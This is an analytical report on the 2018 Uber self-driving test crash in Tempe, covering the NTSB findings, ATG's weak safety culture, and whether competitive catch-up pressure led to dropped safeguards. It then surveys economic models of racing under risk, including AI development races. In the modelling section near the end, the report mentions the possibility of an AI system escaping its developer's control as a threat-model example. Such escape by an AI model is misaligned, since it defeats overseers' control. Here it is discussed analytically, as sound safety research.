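This is close to a best case, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the Volvo was travelling at or just above that. The function could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, which would leave 15 mph from a starting speed of 43 mph, although the car was already slowing for its turn.

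Physical tests broadly support Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The NTSB's conclusion that Volvo's systems might have prevented the crash, or at least made it less severe, seems about right.

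The warning alone might have helped. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car had about 48 metres left and needed about 22 to stop, by the same kind of calculation as before. Vasquez would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up and start braking hard, instead of the 0.2 seconds Uber's alarm gave her.

### What the operator was doing

Before the trip, Vasquez put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet that operators used to report events. Records from the streaming service show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. Using video from the camera facing her, the NTSB found that she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

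Vasquez began the last of these glances about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and kept her eyes down for five seconds. She looked up at about the time the software began its one-second wait for her to act. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet. According to the tablet's logs, she had last used it 19 minutes earlier, and nothing on it had needed her input since.

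Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the forward-facing video suggests. In the video, Herzberg appears out of the darkness only two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look hard to avoid. In one test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in similar dark clothing, with a bicycle, from 637 feet away. That officer knew what to look for, so the distance is an upper limit for an ordinary driver.

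The NTSB's estimate of how long an attentive driver would have had to respond starts after the radar detected Herzberg, because the car was still coming out of a curve at that moment and drivers seldom scan beyond their own lane in a bend. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, with 243 feet (74 metres) to go. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. This looks cautious, because a full stop from 44 mph takes about 21 metres, leaving about 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds, to notice her and react.

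Tempe police used a shorter distance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), they calculated that an attentive Vasquez could have reacted 143 feet before impact and stopped 42.6 feet short of Herzberg. Phoenix New Times reports that 143 feet was the distance at which 85 per cent of motorists could have seen Herzberg. If so, the police's 42.6-foot margin looks generous, because it allows less than half a second between seeing her and braking fully. It is safer to rely on the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

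The police blamed Vasquez's distraction for the crash, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Her distraction was decisive only because so few other safeguards were in place. ATG had deliberately left some out, and others were missing because of faults or lapses that nobody had corrected.

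| Protective layer | State that night | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's path prediction | Running, but did not put Herzberg in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact | The software discarded her tracking history at each change of label and had no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk |
| Uber's emergency braking | Held back for one second, then replaced by a plan to slow gently | ATG feared false alarms and did not let the software brake fully just to soften a crash |
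| Uber's alarm to the operator | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | The design gave no alert when action suppression began |
| Volvo's collision warning | Off | Volvo's and ATG's radars used the same frequencies |
| Volvo's AEB | Off | The radars shared frequencies, and the brake module could not rank competing commands |
| Operator | Looking down for five of the last six seconds | Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had probably grown complacent about the automation |
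| Second operator | Absent | ATG had moved to one operator per car the previous autumn, partly to run more cars |
| Camera facing the operator | Recording, with nobody watching live | Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos |

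## What the investigators found about Uber's safety culture

In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, the NTSB determined its probable cause. This was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system", because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB named three failures by ATG as contributing factors and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture:

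- ATG's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Its oversight of the operators was ineffective.
- It had no adequate way to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works.

Two more contributing factors lay outside the company. Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's Department of Transportation did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and listing the operator first does not mean she was the most at fault. Her distraction set off the crash, and ATG's failures help explain why one person's distraction could kill someone.

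### ATG and the four parts of a safety management system

ATG fell short on all four parts of an SMS, starting with policy. It had no safety plan, no operational safety division and no document assigning responsibility for assessing risk. It did have a technical team for system safety, but ATG's head of operations was also its safety manager, so the same person had to get cars onto the road and judge whether they should be there. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG relied on Uber's eight company "norms" to guide safety. None of them mentions safety. One is "We make bold bets", and another includes "a bias for action and accountability".

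ATG's clearest failure in risk management was that it had no adequate safeguard for jaywalkers, whom its software did not expect. ATG's audit after the crash also recommended that it "consistently" require cars to pass track and offline tests before testing on public roads, which implies that it had not always done so. This is the closest thing to evidence of hurry in the NTSB's files on ATG's operations, though a company may also skip tests because it is disorganised.

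Safety assurance was especially weak. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. ATG fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal. Because supervisors checked so rarely, the real number was probably much higher. ATG could not tell the NTSB how often it checked, because it kept records only when it found a violation.

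Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber had 16 supervisors for its 254 operators in Tempe, or about 16 operators each, so a supervisor could have watched ten minutes of each operator's driving every week in under three hours. If Vasquez often looked down as much as she did on the night of the crash, one ten-minute sample would probably have been enough to catch her.

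ATG relied mainly on an attentive human to protect against software errors, so the 18 violations should also have led it to question its whole approach. An organisation with working safety assurance would have asked whether firing and retraining individuals was enough, or whether the job itself made people stop paying attention.

ATG promoted safety, but inconsistently. It covered the phone rule in training and put up posters about it in Tempe. But the rule was part of a larger booklet, and operators did not sign it separately, though that is usual in the industry. ATG's only communication to operators about fatigue was a memo it sent to their supervisors in February 2018.

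ATG also neglected its own drug-testing policy, which called for tests before employment, at random, on suspicion and after a crash. Only recruits who started by the end of May 2017 took a test before joining. Vasquez joined in June and never took one. Her supervisor, who reached the scene immediately after the crash, did not ask her to take one.

Not all of these lapses contributed to Herzberg's death. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had impaired Vasquez. She had signed a general form agreeing to follow ATG's rules, so a separate signature for the phone policy would probably have changed little. The NTSB reasonably treats such lapses as signs of a poor safety culture, but an investigator who searches any young company after a death will find some neglected paperwork. The unwatched videos and the missing provision for jaywalkers are much stronger evidence because they relate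 directly to how the crash happened.

### Automation complacency

People are bad at watching for rare failures. Researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB found that drivers had relied too much on partial automation in crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. The problem gets worse as the technology improves, because someone who rarely sees a failure becomes less likely to notice the next one. Vasquez had supervised the automated system for 152 hours and completed the Tempe loop 73 times.

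The NTSB accepted that Vasquez deliberately streamed a television show at the wheel, and also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. She chose to break a rule she knew, but ATG could still have predicted that some of its operators would. Its main countermeasure was to tell them to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and nobody regularly checked whether they did.

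A second person in the car helps with this. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on test operators, argues that a colleague makes the work less boring and that a driver sitting beside one is unlikely to stop paying attention altogether. The driver can also look away for a couple of seconds while the other person watches the road. The NTSB also thought a second operator might notice a hazard and would remind the driver of what the job was.

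Complacency doesn't fit well with the idea that developers in last place are the most dangerous. Uber's cars needed help often. Even at ATG's target of 13 miles per intervention, an operator would have intervened almost once per loop. Most of those interventions may have been too minor to keep operators alert, but Waymo's operators had far less to do. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* describes a lone Waymo operator who dozed off and crashed, without hurting anyone. Waymo then put two people in its cars on night shifts. A leader with more reliable software therefore needs stronger protection against complacency, even though its software is less likely to cause a crash.

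### What ATG changed by December 2018

ATG stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and started again nine months later, on 20 December 2018. By then it had made most of the obvious fixes.

| Change | What it required |
|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and AEB stay on while ATG's software drives | A different frequency for ATG's radars, and rules agreed with Volvo for competing brake commands |
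| The software no longer waits before emergency braking, and can brake hard just to soften a crash | Software changes, which ATG phased in gradually |
| Two operators in every car | More staff time per mile |
| A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and alerts a supervisor | A system from an outside supplier |
| No more than four hours in the driver's seat per shift | Different rosters |
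| A safety department independent of the development and testing teams | Reorganisation, and hiring people with experience in safety management |
| Any employee can ask for testing to stop over a safety concern | A reporting procedure |

Several of these changes needed no new technology. ATG had used two operators until the previous autumn, and could have limited driving hours at any time. It solved even the radar conflict within nine months. ATG's earlier choices therefore look more like decisions about which safety measures were worth waiting for than necessities.

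This argument has two limits. First, ATG learned from the crash which gaps mattered, and managers in 2017 did not have that information. Second, ATG resumed testing under much easier conditions, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It reported that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms at those speeds, but this does not show that it could have safely removed the delay on a 45 mph road in Tempe.

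However, ATG could have tested at lower speeds from the start. At the braking rate that Tempe police measured, a car stops in about 7 metres from 25 mph, compared with 21 metres from 44 mph. Slower tests would have taught ATG less about faster roads, and fixing the radars first would have delayed it by months. A developer with a comfortable lead can accept these drawbacks more easily, so the quick repairs are at least consistent with catch-up pressure.

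Changing the culture took longer. Uber commissioned an outside review, led by the law firm LeClairRyan and a former NTSB chairman, Christopher Hart. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) reports that the review quoted the psychologist James Reason, who held that a safety culture grows out of practical measures and collective learning rather than appearing ready-made after an organisation's "near-death experience". Some of the review's recommendations were very basic, such as giving every position a complete and current job description. In May 2019 ATG's safety management system was still at an early stage, and the head of operational safety expected its full introduction to take four or five years.

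A commentary on Uber's published safety plan, *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), praised its emphasis on safety culture and operator training. For the hardware, the commentary said it was hard to tell how much of the standard safety process ATG had completed for critical functions such as handing control back to the operator.

### The end of ATG

Uber reached an undisclosed settlement with Herzberg's family. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and ATG closed the Tempe site in May 2018 and laid off its staff, including Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment five years later.

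ATG did not last long enough to finish its SMS. In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). A month later, BNN Bloomberg (2020) described infighting over ATG's future. Khosrowshahi had asked Meyhofer to explore open-sourcing its technology, which Meyhofer thought too complicated. Uber sold ATG to the self-driving company Aurora that year. Uber's former rival Waymo became a partner, and by 2025 Waymo was expanding partly through Uber's app (Fortune, 2025).

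The NTSB had recommended that ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, complete its safety management system. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed in April 2024 and notes that another developer had acquired ATG, so nobody can now tell whether the reforms would have lasted under a new deadline.

### Did Uber's lag cause these failures?

None of the NTSB's 19 findings is about competition or schedule, but this is only weak evidence that neither mattered. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, and although it can recommend a safety management system, it can't recommend that a company catch up with its competitors. The investigators also relied on Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) to explain some of its own decisions. ATG supplied the reason for dropping the second operator, and the investigation's operations group had two members, an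 NTSB investigator and Uber's head of system safety.

The case for catch-up pressure therefore rests on trial exhibits, leaked documents, journalism and ATG's remark that single operators let it run more test cars. The Los Angeles Times report says Uber "scrambled to catch up" with Waymo. It also quotes Khosrowshahi's warning, eight months after the crash, that competitive pressure "may lead developers to stay silent on remaining development challenges". He was writing about secrecy among developers in general, not about removing safeguards, so the warning falls just short of an admission.

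Uber's public statements before the crash are mixed on how urgently it needed to catch up. In June 2016, two months after Kalanick's private instruction that going slower was not an option, Uber's product chief, Jeff Holden, told Fortune (2016), "It's important to be not last." Holden explained that Uber's real fear was that a rival would deploy driverless cars on a large scale and capture much of the market. In February 2018, Khosrowshahi promised autonomous vehicles on Uber's network "in less than a year", according to Fortune (2018). But he was talking about partnerships, so he may have meant other companies' cars. If Uber could buy the technology from someone else, being behind was a bigger problem for ATG than for Uber.

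ATG's remark about running more cars is the best official evidence, and its staffing records allow a rough check on it. The Tempe operators worked in ten teams, three of which were on shift at the time of the crash. If the teams were equal in size, about 76 people were on shift for a fleet of 40 cars, enough to put two people in 38 of them. Vasquez worked 40 hours a week but had operated test cars for only 234 hours since the previous summer. Tempe therefore does not seem to have been short of operators by March 2018, though this estimate ignores absences and breaks, and staffing may have been tighter when ATG made the change. The saving made more sense for a fleet that ATG expected to grow, which fits its plan to start a driverless service that December.

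Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave almost the opposite explanation in a statement attached to the report. He wrote that ATG dropped the second operator because "everything was going so well" and the tablet had made tagging easier. He saw this as automation complacency among managers. The leaked intervention figures make it hard to believe that the software was working well. But ATG's cars had completed tens of thousands of loops in Tempe without killing anyone, and managers who saw mainly that record might have relaxed without thinking about Waymo.

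Inexperience is the strongest rival explanation. ATG grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in three years, and several of its failures, such as skipping random drug tests and not watching videos from cameras already in the cars, did almost nothing to bring a launch nearer. A company cutting corners for speed would probably drop the safeguards that slowed it down and keep the rest. ATG neglected both kinds, which suggests that nobody with enough authority was thinking about safety as a whole.

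But inexperience cannot explain everything. Employees objected to the loss of the second operator, and Miller's email described many of the problems before anyone died. Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* notes that ATG approached the Rand Corporation, a research institute, in 2017 for help developing a safety framework for automated vehicles. So some people at ATG were thinking about safety before the crash. The company also hired experienced safety managers soon after the crash, and could presumably have done so earlier.

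Uber's inexperience may itself have been a result of being behind. If Uber grew so fast because it was behind, a comparison that adjusted for each developer's experience would understate how much catch-up pressure contributed to the crash, because it would exclude the part that came through inexperience.

Arizona regulated testing lightly and required no application from developers that kept a person in the car. That explains why nobody stopped ATG, but not why ATG took the risks, since Waymo tested under the same rules. The loose supervision was also partly Uber's own choice, because ATG had sent cars to Arizona after California stopped its trial.

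The effects of Uber's general culture are harder to separate from the effects of being behind. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the US road safety regulator, told the Los Angeles Times that safety "was never No. 1 on their list" from the time Uber started. A company used to making bold bets might have tested just as aggressively if it had been ahead. The exhibits from the Waymo trial can't show how cautious Kalanick would have been in the lead.

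Engineering problems partly explain the limits on both braking systems. But they did not require ATG to also remove the second operator, and it did so when those limits had made a person's attention more important.

### What other developers did

ATG's decision to use one operator per car is evidence about Uber because it was unusual among developers. Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber* found only one other developer, Waymo, that tested with single operators on public roads. Ford and its partner Argo AI used two people. In November 2018, Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* still described pairs as typical.

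Waymo switched to single operators in 2015, six years after the project began and after a million miles on the road. It told Jalopnik that it used them only with validated hardware and software, and kept two people in the car for new equipment, new cities and new types of road. ATG made the same change about two years after its founding. At the weekly mileages reported for 2017, it had probably driven roughly a million miles by then too. The main difference was that ATG's software was still developing quickly and needed frequent help. ATG adopted Waymo's staffing even though its software was less reliable, which is what one would expect from a developer in a hurry.

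Ford was also behind Waymo, but it kept two people in each car, so being behind was not enough to make a developer drop this safeguard. Fortune's *Who’s Winning the Self-Driving Car Race?* (2018) reported in May that "everyone is chasing" Waymo and that even its nearest rivals were at least a year behind. Uber may have felt the threat more strongly because driverless taxis endangered its main business, or it may have been less careful, but two firms are too few to tell.

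NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the board also remained concerned about the safety culture of the "numerous other" developers doing similar tests. If he was right, the problem may have come more from the race as a whole, or from the youth of the industry, than from Uber's position in the race.

The best comparison may be between Uber before the crash and Uber after it. Nine months without road tests must have left ATG further behind, and in September 2018 its senior team was still hearing that it had to demonstrate something publicly by 2019. Yet when ATG resumed testing, it used two operators, live monitoring and a speed limit of 25 mph. It took far less risk under at least as much pressure to catch up. The crash had also brought investigators, bad publicity and a suspension in Arizona, so the comparison does not refute the catch-up claim.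 But it shows that the threat of serious enough consequences from another accident can outweigh the pressure of being behind.

### How strong each link is

Uber's case supports some of the steps from falling behind to an accident much better than others. It is well established that Uber was behind and that its leaders were alarmed about it. There is also good evidence of internal deadlines, although much of it comes from anonymous employees, and some of the pressure came from fear that Khosrowshahi would close the division. The NTSB's report establishes that ATG removed safeguards, that the remaining ones did not catch the software's errors, and that Herzberg died as a result.

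The evidence that the deadlines caused the missing safeguards is weak. Pressure to catch up probably contributed to ATG's removal of the second operator, and it may have contributed to testing on public roads before the radars were compatible. It is a poor explanation for the unwatched videos and the missing drug tests. An attentive second operator might well have seen Herzberg in time, so the crash might not have happened without the pressure, but no document shows that ATG would have kept two people in the car if it had been ahead. The NTSB did not examine how Waymo responded to Uber's progress or to the crash, so its investigation offers no evidence on how the leading developers reacted.

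## When being behind makes risk worth taking: the formal models

Formal models offer another way to judge whether being behind leads a developer to take more risk. Modelers specify what a developer gains by winning a race, what it loses in an accident and how far behind it is, then work out whether it would benefit from dropping a safeguard. Some late entrants would, but others do better to wait.

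### Gambling from behind

A football team that is losing 1–0 in the last minute will often send its goalkeeper forward for a corner. This leaves its own goal empty, but losing 2–0 is no worse than losing 1–0. The team in front would be foolish to do the same. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models the same idea in a research race, where firms choose between a method with fairly predictable results and one with erratic results. Under certain conditions, the leader picks the predictable method and the laggard the erratic one. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, an earlier model of two firms, the follower is also more likely to take the riskier research path when both paths need the same effort on average.

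For example, suppose one developer leads by two points, and luck over the rest of the race will change the gap by about one point either way (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1). The laggard wins about 2 per cent of the time. If it switches to a method that makes the same progress on average but doubles the standard deviation, it wins about 16 per cent of the time. The leader's chance falls from 98 to 84 per cent, so the leader has no reason to add uncertainty of its own.

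Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied a continuous contest in which the rivals' choices affect how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not which way it moves on average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, so a leader may start taking risks as its rival closes in.

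These models cover risks to a company's progress, not to safety. An unproven sensor, for example, might put a company a year ahead or set it back a year, but it need not endanger anyone. Removing a safety operator is different, because it speeds up testing on average while adding a small chance that someone dies. A lagging company that cannot cause an accident has no reason to stop gambling however far behind it falls, but when accidents are possible, being further behind can discourage it from taking risks.

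### The laggard that never wins

Armstrong and colleagues model the risk of accidents in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with safety 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing one. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, where e is enmity, or how much worse a rival's success is for the team than its own.

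Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has two options.

- It can undercut the leader. To finish first it must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, so its chance of success is just under s − Δ. This option is worth about s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

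The second team gains by undercutting the leader if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. A higher level would give the second team a reason to undercut, and a lower one would add risk without helping the leader, which wins anyway.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' formula. The laggard then gains nothing by undercutting, because that is worth 0.2 to it and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, undercutting would be worth 0.3 to the laggard and letting the leader win only 0.25. The laggard would therefore undercut the leader and win, with a product less safe than the one the leader would have built at 0.4.

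The laggard never wins in this model, but the threat it poses creates the entire 60 per cent chance of disaster, since a leader without rivals would choose full safety. Because the leader causes every disaster in the model, anyone testing the catch-up claim with accident records would find evidence that leaders are reckless and laggards harmless.

A late entrant affects the leader's safety most when it is just behind. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.1. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader chooses full safety and the laggard no longer affects it. Lower enmity also makes the leader safer. With the lead at 0.2, halving enmity to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8.

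More teams make a close second more likely. If teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that, throughout their model, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In the same example, two such teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability.

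The conclusion that the leader always wins is fragile, because a real leader has to guess how far ahead it is and how badly its rival wants to beat it. A leader that overestimates its lead will choose too much safety, and the rival can then overtake it by being less safe. In the model, every team can also trade safety for speed at the same fixed rate, which may be its least realistic assumption.

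### Laggards that can still win

Stafford and colleagues built a model in which the state that is behind can win. Two states compete for the advantage of having a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each can deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. The versions most likely to win are also the most likely to cause a disaster, which harms both states.

A simplified version shows why some laggards take the risk and others don't. Let winning be worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. A laggard that deploys now wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses to the leader. If the laggard waits, assume the leader wins. Deploying is then the better choice if pe > d(1 − e). The table applies this condition to three laggards, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys.

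| Laggard | Chance of winning if it deploys | Enmity | Value of deploying | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and very hostile | 40% | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.60 | Deploy |
| Capable but less hostile | 40% | 0.15 | −0.175 | −0.15 | Wait |
| Very hostile but far behind | 5% | 0.6 | −0.61 | −0.60 | Wait |

In the full model, waiting is more attractive than this, because a laggard that waits may learn enough to catch up. A capable and very hostile laggard becomes safer as it catches up, because it can match its earlier performance with technology it understands better. But catching up also gives a laggard that was staying out a reason to compete, which makes it more dangerous. The leader may also take more risk against a capable, hostile laggard, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

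In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a laggard cannot make the race safer by catching up, because a smaller lead always lowers the leader's safety. It can in Stafford and colleagues' model, where the laggard may deploy something it barely understands and helping it catch up removes that risk.

ATG's behavior is hard to explain with this model. ATG badly wanted to win, but its cars were far behind Waymo's, and under the model a developer in that position should wait. One possible explanation is that managers act on the chance of winning they believe they have. Managers who took Uber's December 2018 launch date seriously presumably thought they were much closer to launching than they were, so they would have behaved like a laggard with a real chance of winning.

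The same comparison explains another of Stafford and colleagues' results, which they call risk compensation. A laggard with a 40 per cent chance of winning and enmity of 0.3, for example, will deploy only if the chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent (0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7). If the technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the laggard waits. If safety researchers then cut this to 15 per cent, the laggard deploys, and the chance of it causing a disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent. Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because the laggard is already using the technology.

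So safety research can backfire, but only while competitors are holding back from using the most dangerous version. Once they are using it, which is more likely when enmity is high, making it safer helps. Something like risk compensation may also happen within a company, if the NTSB's vice chairman was right that ATG dropped its second operator partly because testing seemed to be going well.

### More developers in the race

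Two economic models from 2026 focus on the number of companies in the race and their reasons for hurrying, rather than on a laggard's position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

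Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

A late entrant can therefore make the race more dangerous just by joining it, even if it is as careful as everyone else. This supports the claim that racing reduces safety, but leaves open whether being behind makes a developer take more risks. Funding can partly offset the effect of an added competitor. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms it may also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. The effect on safety reverses at the same number of firms at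 which achieving AGI stops being worthwhile.

Companies have two reasons to go too fast. Arriving earlier improves their chance of commercial leadership, and they bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes. The paper's example follows three AI labs from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

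Gan found that removing the contest for leadership first would close more than 90 per cent of the gap between these two probabilities. This share is high partly because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, and partly because the contest was removed first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a version where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The contest is important in all these versions, but the precise shares are a poor guide to real companies.

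Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues' formula seems to imply the opposite, since a lead of zero means a safety level of zero. The models disagree because they differ on what a shortcut achieves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team level with its rival can still win by being slightly less safe. In Gan's, complete and immediate sharing prevents this because rivals receive the benefit of the shortcut at once.

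A late entrant may therefore intensify a race if it catches up through its own efforts, but perhaps not if it continually receives the leader's results. Real companies rarely share their results this completely. Gan notes that labs keep some research private and release the rest after a delay, which still allows one of them to get ahead.

### When a late entrant should wait or speed up

Late entrants can also learn from the leader's problems. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or one period later. Neither knows whether its product is safe until releasing it, but a firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. A firm that waits can run imperfect tests and watch what happens to its rival. Because AI companies use similar methods, a flaw in one product makes a flaw in the other more likely.

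Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that both firms' products are safe and a 20 per cent chance that both are unsafe. A firm that releases now earns 2 if its product is safe and pays 10 in liability if it is not, so it expects to lose 0.4 in the current period (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10). If its rival is releasing now anyway, the firm can avoid that loss by waiting a period and entering only if the rival's product proves safe. Being late would reduce its later profits only if the products are safe, so rushing makes sense only if that reduction would be more than 0.5 (0.4 ÷ 0.8).

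This creates two opposite mistakes, judged by the firms' joint profit. When the risk is fairly low, firms may release too early to avoid losing customers to a rival. When it is somewhat higher, each may hold back, hoping the other will experiment, even though releasing would raise their joint profit. When it is higher still, neither releases, which is the right decision for both.

Firms are more likely to release a product prematurely when being first brings a larger advantage. They are also more likely to do so when their products are more similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, and the firm that arrives late will have missed out on a real market. In some cases, each firm releases early only because it expects its rival to do so, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait.

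In the model, a late entrant whose rival is already on the market has a clear reason to wait, because the rival has already taken the advantage of being first and the entrant can observe the rival's experience for free. The entrant should hurry instead if it would lose many customers with every further delay, or if it can learn little about its own product from the rival's experience.

Choi and colleagues suggest that their framework also applies to self-driving cars, but developers benefit from a rival's experience only if it applies to their own systems. Waymo's safety record could not show whether ATG's software would recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, and Waymo's use of single operators was a poor guide for ATG because ATG's software was less reliable.

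*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race between two firms in which the follower should go as fast as it can. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and a disaster is possible only while the leader's capability is ahead of that knowledge. The follower can therefore race without adding to the danger until it catches up.

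Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium they call pacing, in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. The follower always races, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety knowledge catches up. The two can then advance together as fast as safety knowledge improves. The follower's speed shortens the wait, which makes the leader more willing to pause.

Whether pacing can last depends on the rate at which disasters would occur if the firms raced. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that are level cannot sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, either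 pacing or racing can occur, and firms may get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The distance between them is (1 − g)β, so the range in which firms can get stuck widens as each suffers more from the other's progress. β plays much the same role as enmity in the earlier models. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a firm that develops in private can build a lead before its rival can respond.

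This picture suits dangers that arise only at the highest level of capability, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control when weaker systems could not. It does not fit self-driving cars, because an ATG test car could kill someone no matter how far behind Waymo it was. A late entrant in AI might build systems too weak to escape its control and still cause ordinary accidents.

### Why the models disagree

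Much of the disagreement comes from three assumptions.

| Model | Who bears the harm | Does safety slow development? | Is the prize indivisible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Cabral | Nobody, as there are no accidents | There is no choice about safety | No, the payoff depends on the size of the lead |
| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams equally | Yes, safety is subtracted from capability | Yes, one team wins |
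| Stafford and colleagues | Both states | Yes, it means waiting or using a less capable version | Yes, one state wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms, including those outside the race | Yes, it uses the same resources as speed | Yes, being first is what counts |
| Gan | All labs | Yes, slower research leaves more time to learn about safety | Labs compete for one commercial prize |
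| Choi and colleagues | Society, with the firm paying part as liability | Yes, testing before release takes time | No, a late firm gets a smaller share |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms, through lost profits | Yes, the leader has to slow to the pace of safety knowledge | No, both firms earn profits throughout |

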